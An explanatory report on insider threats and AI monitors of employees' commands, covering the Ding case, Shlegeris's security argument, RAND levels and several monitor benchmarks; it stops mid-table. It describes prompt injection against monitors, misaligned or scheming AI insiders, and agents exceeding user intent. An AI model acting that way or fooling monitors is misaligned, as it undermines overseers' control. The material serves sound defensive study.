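# Using AI to monitor employees for cyber defence, and how it can fail

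## What is an insider threat, and how are employees monitored now?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation's computer systems, or someone using that person's account, misuses that access. A familiar example is an engineer who copies designs for a future employer. Organisations guard against this risk partly by monitoring what employees do. Company systems record logins, commands and file transfers, software searches the records for suspicious activity, and security staff investigate what it finds. People can't read all the records, but some researchers now argue that powerful AI could, and that computer security would become much easier if AI models read the records, checked risky commands before they ran and took over some sensitive jobs that employees now do.

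### Who counts as an insider

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, including contractors and former employees. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* counts complacent and accidental acts as insider threats, as well as malicious ones.

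*Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview from the University of Nebraska Omaha, sorts the damage malicious employees intend into sabotage, theft of intellectual property, fraud, espionage and targeted violence. Careless employees can cause harm without meaning to, for example by mailing a customer list to the wrong address or skipping an inconvenient security step. The overview separates mistakes from negligence because the remedies differ. Better training and procedures help with mistakes, while negligence has more to do with how engaged people are in their work.

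An insider threat can also be an outsider who has obtained an employee's credentials, meaning the password or other proof of identity used to log in. He fits CISA's wording awkwardly, since nobody authorised him. But suppose he sends a clerk a false login page and she types in her password. He is then past the company's outer defences, and its systems treat him as the clerk. He can open whatever she can open, the logs record his actions under her name, and if her account can reset other people's passwords, he can get into their accounts too. Many outside attacks turn into insider problems this way, and careless staff can let the attackers in, as CISA warned in guidance covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*.

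The three can look the same to a defender. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell whether they are acting maliciously or have simply made a mistake (*Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*).

### Why insiders need a different kind of defence

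Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguished insider from outsider threats in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), and the distinction explains why human attention is so scarce here. Nothing a Facebook user types into a new post should ever open a stranger's private messages. Similarly, no program that an Amazon customer runs on a rented server should reach another customer's private storage. Code enforces these rules without anyone watching. There are too many users for people to monitor, and automatic enforcement is possible because each user needs only a narrow set of actions.

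Facebook's engineers maintain the machines that store users' messages and write the code that enforces access rules, so blocking them from those machines and that code would also stop them from working. Companies instead have engineers review each other's code or require a second engineer to approve a dangerous command. Shlegeris sees two advantages for the defender. Employees are few compared with users, and they cannot keep testing the defences until they find a weakness, because an employer who catches them can fire them or have them arrested.

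Security staff also investigate unusual events in the hope of catching outside hackers. Companies use software to limit what their engineers can do. For instance, they may offer a menu of administrative actions known to be safe, so that fewer people need the power to run anything they like on a live system.

Shlegeris wrote that security people did not seem to find the distinction between insiders and outside attackers as important as he did, and several practitioners replied in the comments. One, with a background in enterprise IT, said that security people do take it seriously and already build hard boundaries between insiders. In a large enough company, the administrators who run most of the systems ideally cannot touch the logs of their own actions or the system that grants access, while the security team may have read-only access. Another commenter thought that the distinction blurs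 in practice, because the most damaging outside attackers steal an insider's credentials. This is the reason for the motto "assume breach", which means designing each internal system as though an attacker had already logged in. A third dismissed the framing as coming from too little exposure to IT work, where internal risk has been a concern for decades and the biggest threats are social.

These commenters are describing their own experience under a blog post, so their comments are informed testimony and nothing stronger. The administrator's correction does little to weaken Shlegeris's argument, since dividing up access still leaves someone in each division with plenty of it. The point about stolen credentials is a more serious objection. A thief abroad who uses a clerk's account does not fear dismissal, and if the company locks him out he can try again with another account, so the defender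 loses one of its two advantages. However, monitoring what accounts do after login is useful against both insiders and outsiders with stolen credentials.

### The tools, and the people they need

Most monitoring starts with logs, which are time-stamped records of events on a system, such as who logged in and from where, which command they ran, and which file they opened. Google's logging is unusually well documented because prosecutors described it in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Google logged employees' activity on its network, including transfers to file-sharing services such as Dropbox. It also kept records of badge scans, the network addresses from which people logged in, and two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Keeping these records takes almost no human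 effort, but reading them does, and unless someone reads them before a theft, they are useful only for investigating it afterwards.

Companies combine logs, such as badge and login records, in one database so that software can compare them. Two records can look ordinary separately but contradict each other. At Google, if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. People have to think of each such rule in advance and investigate each signal. The employee may have an innocent explanation, such as a connection that routes traffic through another city.

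Behavioural anomaly scores are meant to replace hand-written rules. Software works out what is normal for each account and scores new activity by how far it is from normal. For example, if an engineer opens an average of 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 documents is five standard deviations above her average and goes to the top of an analyst's queue. She might be stealing files, or she might have just joined a new project. The score measures only how unusual the activity is, so the analyst has to find out the reason. A thief who takes a few files a week may never get a high score.

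Data-loss prevention software inspects what leaves the network and applies rules about its destination, size or content. For example, it might block any file marked confidential and record any upload to a personal storage account. The rules need constant adjustment because they stop legitimate work and bring complaints if they are too strict, and mostly log transfers without blocking them if they are too lax.

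Code review and multi-party authorisation are checks made before an action takes effect. In code review, a colleague reads a change before it reaches any system with sensitive data. Multi-party authorisation requires more than one person to approve a sensitive action. Both depend on the second person paying attention. A reviewer looking for bugs may not be looking for sabotage, and an engineer who approves dozens of requests a day can start approving them all out of habit. One of Shlegeris's commenters pointed out that asking for approval also slows people down, and slow actions rarely cause great damage, even by accident.

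Least privilege, the principle that each user gets only the access the job requires, reduces how much access an organisation has to monitor. But someone has to decide what each job requires, and decide again whenever the job changes, and there is pressure to grant more access. In *Control & Computer Security*, a public conversation with the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly, Shlegeris cited Edward Snowden, who leaked files of the US National Security Agency in 2013. Shlegeris said Snowden asked colleagues for their passwords, claiming that he needed them for his work. That is hard to stop in an organisation full of people who want to help each other get things done. Kelly declined to discuss the facts of the case but said that two-factor authentication now rules out simple password sharing.

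Kelly also said that US government agencies run insider-threat programmes on the assumption that vetting has failed somewhere and a hostile insider is already at work. The team that runs such a programme is small, costs a fraction of what the wider security programme does, and has access to all the data feeds so that it can investigate what it notices. Most minor violations, Kelly said, come from people "trying to get the job done", and Shlegeris replied that these must make malicious violations harder to spot.

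### How a Google engineer got past the controls

Ding's case shows most of these tools in use. The details of how Google detected him come from the indictment, which is the prosecution's account. The jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, but its verdict does not confirm every detail in that account.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied text from the source files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files, and the 2025 version raised the figure to more than 1,000. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence covered more than two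 thousand pages containing trade secrets. They described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. The prosecution's account does not include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the weights are an obvious target for thieves at any AI company.

According to this account, Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. Ding told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It searched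 his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one.

Least privilege had not helped, because Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the material. Investigators eventually found the evidence in Google's records. Prosecutors said that routing the material through Apple Notes helped him escape immediate detection, but did not explain how. It probably helped because a new PDF carries none of the original file's labels or history. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office on three days in December while he was in China. A login from China on any of those days would have produced the mismatch that the location check was meant to detect, but prosecutors did not say whether he logged in or whether the check raised an alert.

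The most revealing failure, though, came after an alarm had worked. On 8 December the investigator had Ding's word and signature, but the proof that he was hiding something was in the company's own logs. According to the trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so the download came after that interview. A full search of his history that week might have prevented it. SecureWorld quoted a practitioner who complained that investigators work out what happened only after the personnel or legal department raises a concern. Google likewise searched only after news came from outside the company.

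A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts because the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, as NDTV Profit reported in *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

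Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The two descriptions seem inconsistent, but neither suggests skilled concealment. One case cannot show how often such thefts succeed, and undetected thieves never reach court.

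### When an AI reads the logs

A monitoring AI is an AI model that reads employees' actions or logs and flags or blocks what looks suspicious. Three numbers measure how well any monitor, human or machine, does this. The detection rate is the share of malicious actions it catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that concern real attacks. If five of 50 alarms concern real attacks, precision is 10%. A monitor can do well on the first two and still have poor precision, because harmless actions vastly outnumber attacks.

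An AI model can also fail in ways that a fixed rule cannot. A jailbreak is input that makes a model act against its rules, such as a message that gets it to approve a command it should block. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data that the model reads, and the model follows them. An employee who knows a model reads the logs could try this by putting an instruction to ignore an upload in the file's name.

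The model may be a risk even if no employee tampers with it, because it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend. In his comments to SecureWorld, Booth counted AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) among a company's insiders. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects CISA added to its guide in September 2026. In the 2025 post, Shlegeris worried about AI agents that do engineering work inside AI companies. He argued that they would need the broad access of employees and, like outsiders, would outnumber the people guarding against them.

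## Why might powerful AI make computer security much easier?

In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Shlegeris (2024) argued that by the time an AI model is worth a state's best efforts to steal, the company that built it will also have powerful AI that its security team can use. He was responding to people who worry about the theft of advanced models and often discuss defence as though security teams would have only today's tools.

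The argument starts with rules that would make organisations safer but take too much human labour to apply widely, such as multi-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve an action. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who each run 200 commands a day, and a colleague needs 30 seconds to read and approve each one. The approvals would take about 1,670 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 200 people. Companies therefore require a second approval only for a few dangerous commands, which a careful thief avoids.

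Other rules only move the problem to another person. Someone hired to read every engineer's commands and files sees more than any of the engineers does, so a foreign intelligence service might bribe her instead. A second person hired to watch her would need watching too. Shlegeris mentioned this old problem of who guards the guards only in passing.

Cheap AI labour removes the first obstacle, because a model could read all 200,000 commands. It may also ease the second, because a model has no debts or relatives that an attacker could exploit, and a company can test it thousands of times before relying on it. But someone still chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what happens to its alarms. The company therefore has fewer people to worry about, but those people have a great deal of power.

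Shlegeris concluded that a company could use AI to check every action instead of a small selection. He also expected fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than with human approval. This second claim depends on the AI being good at the work as well as cheap and plentiful, because an AI that understood little would check every action and misjudge many of them.

### Four uses

Shlegeris proposed four ways to use this labour. The simplest is monitoring. If an engineer types a command that would copy a model's weights to an outside server, an AI reads the command and its context, blocks the command and alerts a colleague.

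Trust displacement means having an AI perform a sensitive task so that employees no longer need the access the task requires. For example, an administrator who wants to restart a crashed server would ask an AI in plain English, instead of having permission to run any command on that server.

AI could also manage permissions in much finer detail. Shlegeris says that SELinux, which restricts what each program on a Linux computer may do, is so annoying to configure that almost nobody outside the military uses it. An AI could write the hundred lines of permissions that one script needs, run the script, see what failed and correct the list.

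Finally, AI could investigate suspicious events, which security software detects faster than people can look into them. If a program starts sending data to an unfamiliar address at night, an AI could read the program's code and work out why. This might have helped Google in Ding's case, since its logs already contained evidence of his earlier uploads when an investigator interviewed him.

A better-known hope is that AI will find and fix software flaws before attackers can use them. Software companies are fixing more flaws, and Microsoft's September 2026 update repaired a record of roughly 972, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026). Shlegeris agreed that this work was important but proposed something different. Fixing every bug in a company's software would not hinder an employee who, like Ding, misused legitimate access.

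### How hard the weights are to protect

Shlegeris had in mind the demanding goal of keeping model weights from a capable state that badly wants them. The usual scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts in security and AI. *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by which attackers a system at each level should stop.

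| Level | Attackers | One of the measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Logs of all sensitive interactions with the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Continuous manual monitoring of those interactions |
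| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervised access for everyone |

RAND's wording becomes weaker at the top of the scale. Systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of them. Even so, RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected companies to need help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

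The scale includes insiders only from SL3, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Much of what RAND recommends against insiders, such as reading records and approving sensitive actions, is the kind of human work that Shlegeris wants to give to AI. The size of the weights also helps the defender, because they can take up terabytes and would be harder to steal unnoticed than Ding's PDF files.

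However, insiders are only part of the problem. RAND listed 38 methods attackers might use to get at the weights. An AI that reads employees' actions could help against several of them, including stolen passwords and bribery, but could do little about an armed break-in or a supplier who tampers with a chip before delivery. RAND warned that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so even perfect monitoring of insiders would not bring a company to SL5. Shlegeris concentrated on insiders because most outside attackers begin by impersonating one. His measures would therefore probably be widely useful, but the states that SL5 is meant to stop are also the best able to find another way in.

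RAND's experts disagreed most about the top two security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

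*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, later made the target more specific. It describes an operation equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who might spend years on it with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It counts misaligned AI models as insider threats, but its draft contains no measures specific to them.

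RAND has also extended its security levels from model weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). An employee can pass on some of these in a brief conversation, and an AI that reads every command on the company's computers won't detect it.

### What the argument assumes

Shlegeris imagined an AI with a very good understanding of computer networks and of what is happening inside the company. Knowledge of the company matters as much as technical knowledge. For example, a command that copies terabytes of weights to new machines may be routine on the day a team moves to another data centre but alarming a week later. A model without information about the company's plans couldn't distinguish the two cases, however extensive its technical knowledge.

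He also assumed a trusted model, meaning one that isn't trying to undermine the security measures it is part of. A company that doubted its model would need further precautions. He expected these to be mostly sting operations, in which the company stages an opportunity for misconduct to see whether anyone takes it.

Another assumption is that insiders can't practise freely against the real system. Suppose a trick gets past the AI once in 100 attempts. An attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.63. If the company catches and fires employees after one failure, an employee has a 1% chance. This is why Shlegeris thought a monitor might be good enough even if a determined tester could fool it. He acknowledged that spies could go home and practise on public models, and a thief with several stolen passwords would get more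 than one attempt.

Finally, companies have to be willing to adopt these measures. Shlegeris wrote in 2024 that AI companies were not planning to, though they might be able to do so quickly once powerful AI was available. He thought a company like Google or Amazon, which had already invested heavily in access control, would have the necessary software. The newsletter AI Lab Watch expressed pessimism about companies' intentions and said that neither Anthropic nor its competitors seemed on track to protect model weights from states by 2027.

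Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether the measures would radically reduce computer security risk overall, and said he had no airtight case that SL5 would be trivial. He thought it plausible that security would be "quite simple to resolve" if AI companies made it a priority. His firmest claim was that AI with the understanding he described should make it possible to drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data.

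### Early objections, and what has changed

One commenter on Shlegeris's post, who had experience managing permissions, doubted that the measures would be easy to adopt, mainly because so much of security is not technical. An AI can read only what someone has recorded, and keeping good records takes a large investment. Many organisations don't monitor DNS traffic, the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address, because there is too much of it. Employees who know that the company monitors one way of entering commands can use another. They also dislike changing how they work, and those at a fast-moving AI company may threaten to join a competitor if security slows them down. But the commenter thought employees would have their own reasons to switch if asking an AI turned out to be faster than doing the job by hand.

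More recent work on SL5 gives this objection some support. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide, including help from government counterintelligence. The agenda also argues that each additional layer of protection costs a company much more, while the benefits go largely to the rest of society. Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings and hardware because companies can't add them at short notice. For staff, their main measures are vetting, graded monitoring and rules that require two people, and none of these depends on an AI reading what employees do. All of this is expert judgement, and nobody has tested it against a company that uses AI as Shlegeris proposed. Still, his hope that companies could act quickly seems much more realistic for software than for buildings.

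Other commenters argued about whether the models of 2024 were good enough. One thought they were far from it, since attackers could fool them and they would "break things all the time" even when nobody was attacking them. Another replied that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for identifying suspicious actions. A third guessed that companies could start work on permissions immediately, on monitoring when GPT-4.5 arrived, and on trust displacement with GPT-5.

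OpenAI has since released both of those models, and newer ones have overtaken them. It is now hard to argue that AI knows too little about computers. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had found many zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The day after Anthropic announced the model, an administrator of the web forum LessWrong warned users about the site's security in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*.

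Finding flaws is a different skill from judging employees, though. A model can test a suspected flaw by attacking a copy of the program, but it has no similar way to check an engineer's intentions, and the same command may be a theft or a routine backup. The results from Mythos therefore address only part of the 2024 objection, because they don't measure how often a monitor would be wrong about people. Developers have begun to build such monitors, including aegish, which appeared in February 2026 and uses language models to block malicious commands before they run.

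Another commenter raised a testing problem that better models also don't remove. A company can find out whether its new model is more capable than the last one by trying it. A new security design is harder to check because it has to resist every attack, including those that neither the company nor its AI has thought of. The first operating systems and encryption schemes were insecure, and this commenter expected the first AI-run security systems to be insecure too. That counts against rushing to adopt the whole scheme just when a state is trying hardest to break in.

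Shlegeris has returned to the assumption that the AI is trustworthy. In Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, published in July 2025, he and a co-author asked what would happen if the AI guarding a company were secretly working against it. They thought it would be very hard for such an AI to conspire with a human spy if the company regularly ran sting operations, although the AI could help spies indirectly by weakening the company's overall security. They still thought heavy use of AI might completely remove the risk from spies, but if the company couldn't trust that AI, it would be taking on a huge risk from the AI itself.

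## How does an AI check commands before they run, and how accurate is it?

The simplest of Shlegeris's four uses is to have an AI read each command and stop the dangerous ones. It is also the easiest to test, and several groups have now tested it. One prototype, aegish, is a shell (the program in which engineers type commands to a computer) that checks commands this way. Guido Bergman built it in five weeks for a course on AI safety.

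### From typing a command to running it

Suppose an engineer types a command that runs a script called update.sh. The name doesn't show what the script does, so aegish adds the script's contents to what the model will read. It also replaces abbreviations in the command with the values they stand for. An administrator can set a role for each user, because reading a protected file may be routine for someone who maintains the system but alarming for anyone else.

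Next, fixed rules block commands that are almost never legitimate, such as one that would erase everything on a machine, without spending time or money on the model. If no fixed rule applies, the model receives the command, the context and 13 instructions in plain English, and the first instruction that fits decides the outcome. An administrator can change the policy by editing a few sentences, which is much easier than configuring SELinux.

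The model then allows the command, warns about it or blocks it, and gives a reason. Allowed commands run immediately. After a warning, the user reads the explanation and decides whether to go ahead. A warning helps a careless engineer who is about to delete the wrong folder, but it wouldn't stop a thief, who would confirm the command.

The last step is review by a colleague. aegish records every decision, including the warnings that users override, but doesn't send the records to anyone, so whoever installs it has to arrange the review. Shlegeris's version would alert a colleague each time it blocked a command. It would also let a mildly suspicious command run and flag it for review without telling the user, so that a thief wouldn't know anyone was checking.

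A company also has to decide what aegish should do when the model's provider is offline. aegish can either block every command, which stops all work, or show a warning for every command, which a determined user can ignore.

### How this compares with a second person's approval

This resembles multi-party authorisation with a model in place of the second engineer. The engineer has some advantages, since she may know what the team is planning this week and can ask about a request that puzzles her, but her time is expensive. Checking the 200,000 daily commands would keep more than 200 human approvers busy. The models in aegish's test cost between $0.59 and $12.89 per 1,000 commands, so using them to check the same number would cost between $118 and $2,578 a day.

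Delay is a bigger problem than price. Bergman estimated that most of the models would take 10 to 15 seconds per command in normal use. At 10 seconds each, an engineer who runs 200 commands a day would spend about 33 minutes waiting. Most of what the model reads is the same every time, and if the provider stored that part, the wait might fall to two or three seconds, though this is a projection. A company can also run a model on its own hardware. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 46 milliseconds per command for an openly available model on their own server, a delay an engineer wouldn't notice.

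### What aegish caught

Bergman tested nine models on 676 harmful commands and 496 harmless ones. For a harmful command, only a block counted as correct. A warning counted as a miss because an attacker can dismiss it. For a harmless command, allowing it or warning about it counted as correct.

| Model | Harmful commands blocked | Harmless commands accepted | Cost per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
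| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 99.0% | $1.12 |
| Llama Primus | 96.4% | 96.8% | $1.46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 95.9% | 98.4% | $1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.0% | $2.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 97.8% | $7.13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 98.8% | $2.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 100% | $12.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 88.3% | 98.6% | $0.59 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 78.6% | 100% | not listed |

Four of the nine models passed Bergman's target detection rate of 95%. The differences among these four are small, since one percentage point is about seven commands, and the second, third and fourth models are effectively tied.

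The models did best on commands with an obvious purpose. All nine blocked all 19 commands that would connect the machine to an attacker and hand over control. They did worst on a group of 34 commands that cause harm indirectly, through programs with ordinary uses, blocking 57% of them on average. When they blocked a harmless command, it was usually one that opens a desktop program such as a web browser or file manager. The models' explanation was that such programs can start other programs that aegish wouldn't check, which is true, but a company could exempt the desktop programs it trusts.

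The figures for harmless commands are inflated because warnings didn't count against a model. A model that warned about every command would have scored 100% on the harmless ones, even though the constant warnings would have annoyed its users. The choice of scoring makes a large difference for Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model specialised in security, which had a perfect score on harmless commands but only warned about 128 of the harmful ones.

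### Why the larger models did worse

Claude Haiku 4.5 beat two larger and more expensive Claude models, and GPT-5 Mini beat GPT-5.1. Much of the difference between the Claude models comes from Anthropic's content filters, so their scores are weak evidence that mid-size models are better at this job. The filters can withhold an answer when a request looks like an attempt to attack a computer, as a list of harmful commands does. They left 29 of Sonnet's answers and 21 of Opus's empty, but none of Haiku's, and the test scored an empty answer as a miss.

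If those empty answers counted as blocks, Sonnet's detection rate would rise to 97.2%, second only to Gemini 3 Flash, and Opus's to 95.1%, four commands behind Haiku. A company could get this result by having its shell block any command that gets no answer. But security staff often run commands that look like attacks as part of their work, so this might block them often.

Opus allowed only two harmful commands, but it also lost points through caution, because it warned about 28 that the test required it to block. Better instructions might fix that. GPT-5.1's failures were more serious. It allowed 32 harmful commands, compared with 13 for GPT-5 Mini, and no filter explains the difference. None of the models was told to reason step by step before answering, which might have helped with the indirect commands.

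### How much the aegish test can show

The harmful commands came from GTFOBins, a public list of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse. The list was probably in the models' training data, so the test may partly measure memorisation. The test also included no commands written to get past this particular model, though an insider who knew about the monitor might write some.

Another weakness is that Bergman both wrote the model's instructions and decided which commands were harmful. Bergman also removed from the harmless set any command that a model following the instructions should block. The score therefore measures agreement with one person's judgement as well as skill. A later review found seven software-installation commands that were labelled harmful although the instructions did not require the model to block them. Relabelling them would change each model's detection rate by at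 most about one percentage point. The harmless commands were also very easy to classify. Only about 4% contained anything related to security, and a language model had generated 206 of the 496.

The test involved no real employees, which matters more for insider threats than any of the limitations above. None of the steps in Ding's thefts looked harmful by itself, and aegish judges each command without any memory of earlier ones. The test also didn't require models to work out whether someone was allowed to do what they were doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date, but a newer model given the same single line of text would still have no information about the person's earlier commands or permissions.

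Security testing, by hand and with AI tools, found weaknesses that the benchmark had missed. Most were in the software around the model, which the benchmark doesn't cover because it only measures how well a model judges commands. The testing led to several of aegish's safeguards, including some of the processing of commands before the model reads them, and limits that the operating system enforces even when the model is wrong. Some weaknesses remain, and Bergman warned that the system isn't ready for use against real attackers.

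### A test on real operators' commands

Huawei has tested command screening on commands its own staff typed. Operators who maintain a cloud service usually connect through a gateway machine, which can intercept each command before it reaches the live system. In *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures*, Notaro, Haeri and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to screen commands at this gateway. They first trained it on 71,164 public scripts to teach it how commands fit together, and then on labelled commands from Huawei's production systems.

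The labelled set had 47,158 commands in roughly the proportions that Huawei saw in practice. About 80% were safe and 20% were risky, meaning that they could do irreversible damage and required special privileges. Another 0.3% were commands that nobody should ever run. The model caught 91.6% of the dangerous commands, and 97.2% of the commands it flagged were dangerous. That works out to false alarms on about 0.7% of safe commands.

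This is better evidence than aegish's about the commands a monitor would handle at work, because the harmless ones came from people doing their jobs. It is weaker evidence about thieves, since an operator can run a risky command, such as restarting a server, with good intentions. The labels came from Huawei's existing rules, which experts then corrected, so the model partly learned to reproduce those rules. Still, it found several risky commands that the rules had missed. Its 87.5% detection rate on the commands nobody should run means little, because a test set of that size would contain only about 14 of them.

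At a large cloud company, even a model with a good detection rate misses many dangerous commands. Notaro and colleagues assumed three million commands a month, 600,000 of them dangerous. Their model would miss about 50,000 of the dangerous ones. They also claimed it would catch some 60,000 more dangerous commands than the best earlier method, but their own figures give about 8,400.

### Tests on AI agents' commands

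Most newer tests use commands issued by AI agents, and their results apply only partly to employees. A monitor can usually check an agent's command against the user's request, but for an employee the only written reference may be a job description.

Liu and colleagues tested screening tools on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. A language model that judged every command caught 67% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 11% of the harmless ones. Their own tool, CARE, relies mainly on fixed rules. It scores each command by its type of action, which files it touches and whether it matches a known attack, and uses the model only for unclear cases. CARE caught 76% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the harmless ones, with an average delay of 2.3 milliseconds. But if one command in 100 were dangerous, more than half of the commands CARE blocked would be harmless.

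The rules did nearly all of this. CARE consulted the model about 23 of the 549 commands, and the model's only improvement was to release three harmless file transfers that the rules had stopped. In another test, the model made the screening worse. The researchers gave an AI agent harmful tasks and ran the 600 commands it produced in a sealed environment. Without screening, 75% of the commands worked. The rules alone cut this to 37%, but it rose to 53% when the model decided the unclear cases, because the model released commands that the rules had rightly stopped. The same model had written the commands, which may be why it judged them leniently.

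One of CARE's tests used 69 entries from GTFOBins, the list behind aegish's harmful commands. The language model that judged every command caught 61 of the 69, but it wrongly blocked 16 of 69 harmless commands, or 23%. No model in aegish's test wrongly blocked more than 3.2% of harmless commands. The two tests used different models and instructions, but the choice of harmless commands probably matters a lot too. Nearly a third of the pool that Liu and colleagues drew from looked dangerous but was harmless, such as commands that delete temporary files. Engineers run commands like that all the time.

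Anthropic has run larger tests on Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each risky action. In its auto mode, a second AI model decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons carefully about whatever it flagged. It reads the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't.

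On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full process, which adds a second look, wrongly blocked only 0.4%. However, the full process also let through a larger share of dangerous actions than the quick check did. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A monitor that watches employees would also have to judge whether someone had agreed to an action, and would have even less information to judge by.

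The miss rate can be far higher than 17%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test in which auto mode missed up to 81% of the actions it should have stopped. That test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and 36.8% of the actions were of kinds that the model never checks, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. But it does show that the miss rate depends heavily on which actions are allowed to run without a check.

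Giving the model more context seems to help it catch attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic responded mainly by telling the model more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of those attacks that the model missed fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

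Anthropic also compared the model with human approvers. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

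This weakens the case for having people approve everything, but it probably understates how well human approval works under multi-party authorisation. The testers had no real systems to protect and were approving their own agent's work, while an engineer who approves a colleague's command may have to answer for it later. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Its usage figures suggest that people pay more attention to larger decisions, since users reject 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Even Anthropic, the company with the most favourable results, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

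## Can language models find a malicious insider in the logs?

A command checker reads one line and makes one decision. Finding someone like Ding, whose separate steps all looked harmless, requires combining records from different days and systems, sometimes under different people's names. Language models have done this in a small simulated company, where some of the connections were easy to find. There is much less evidence that they could do it in a real company without accusing many innocent people.

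### Five innocent entries

Suppose a company's logs for one week include these entries, scattered among many thousands of others.

| Time | System | Entry | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
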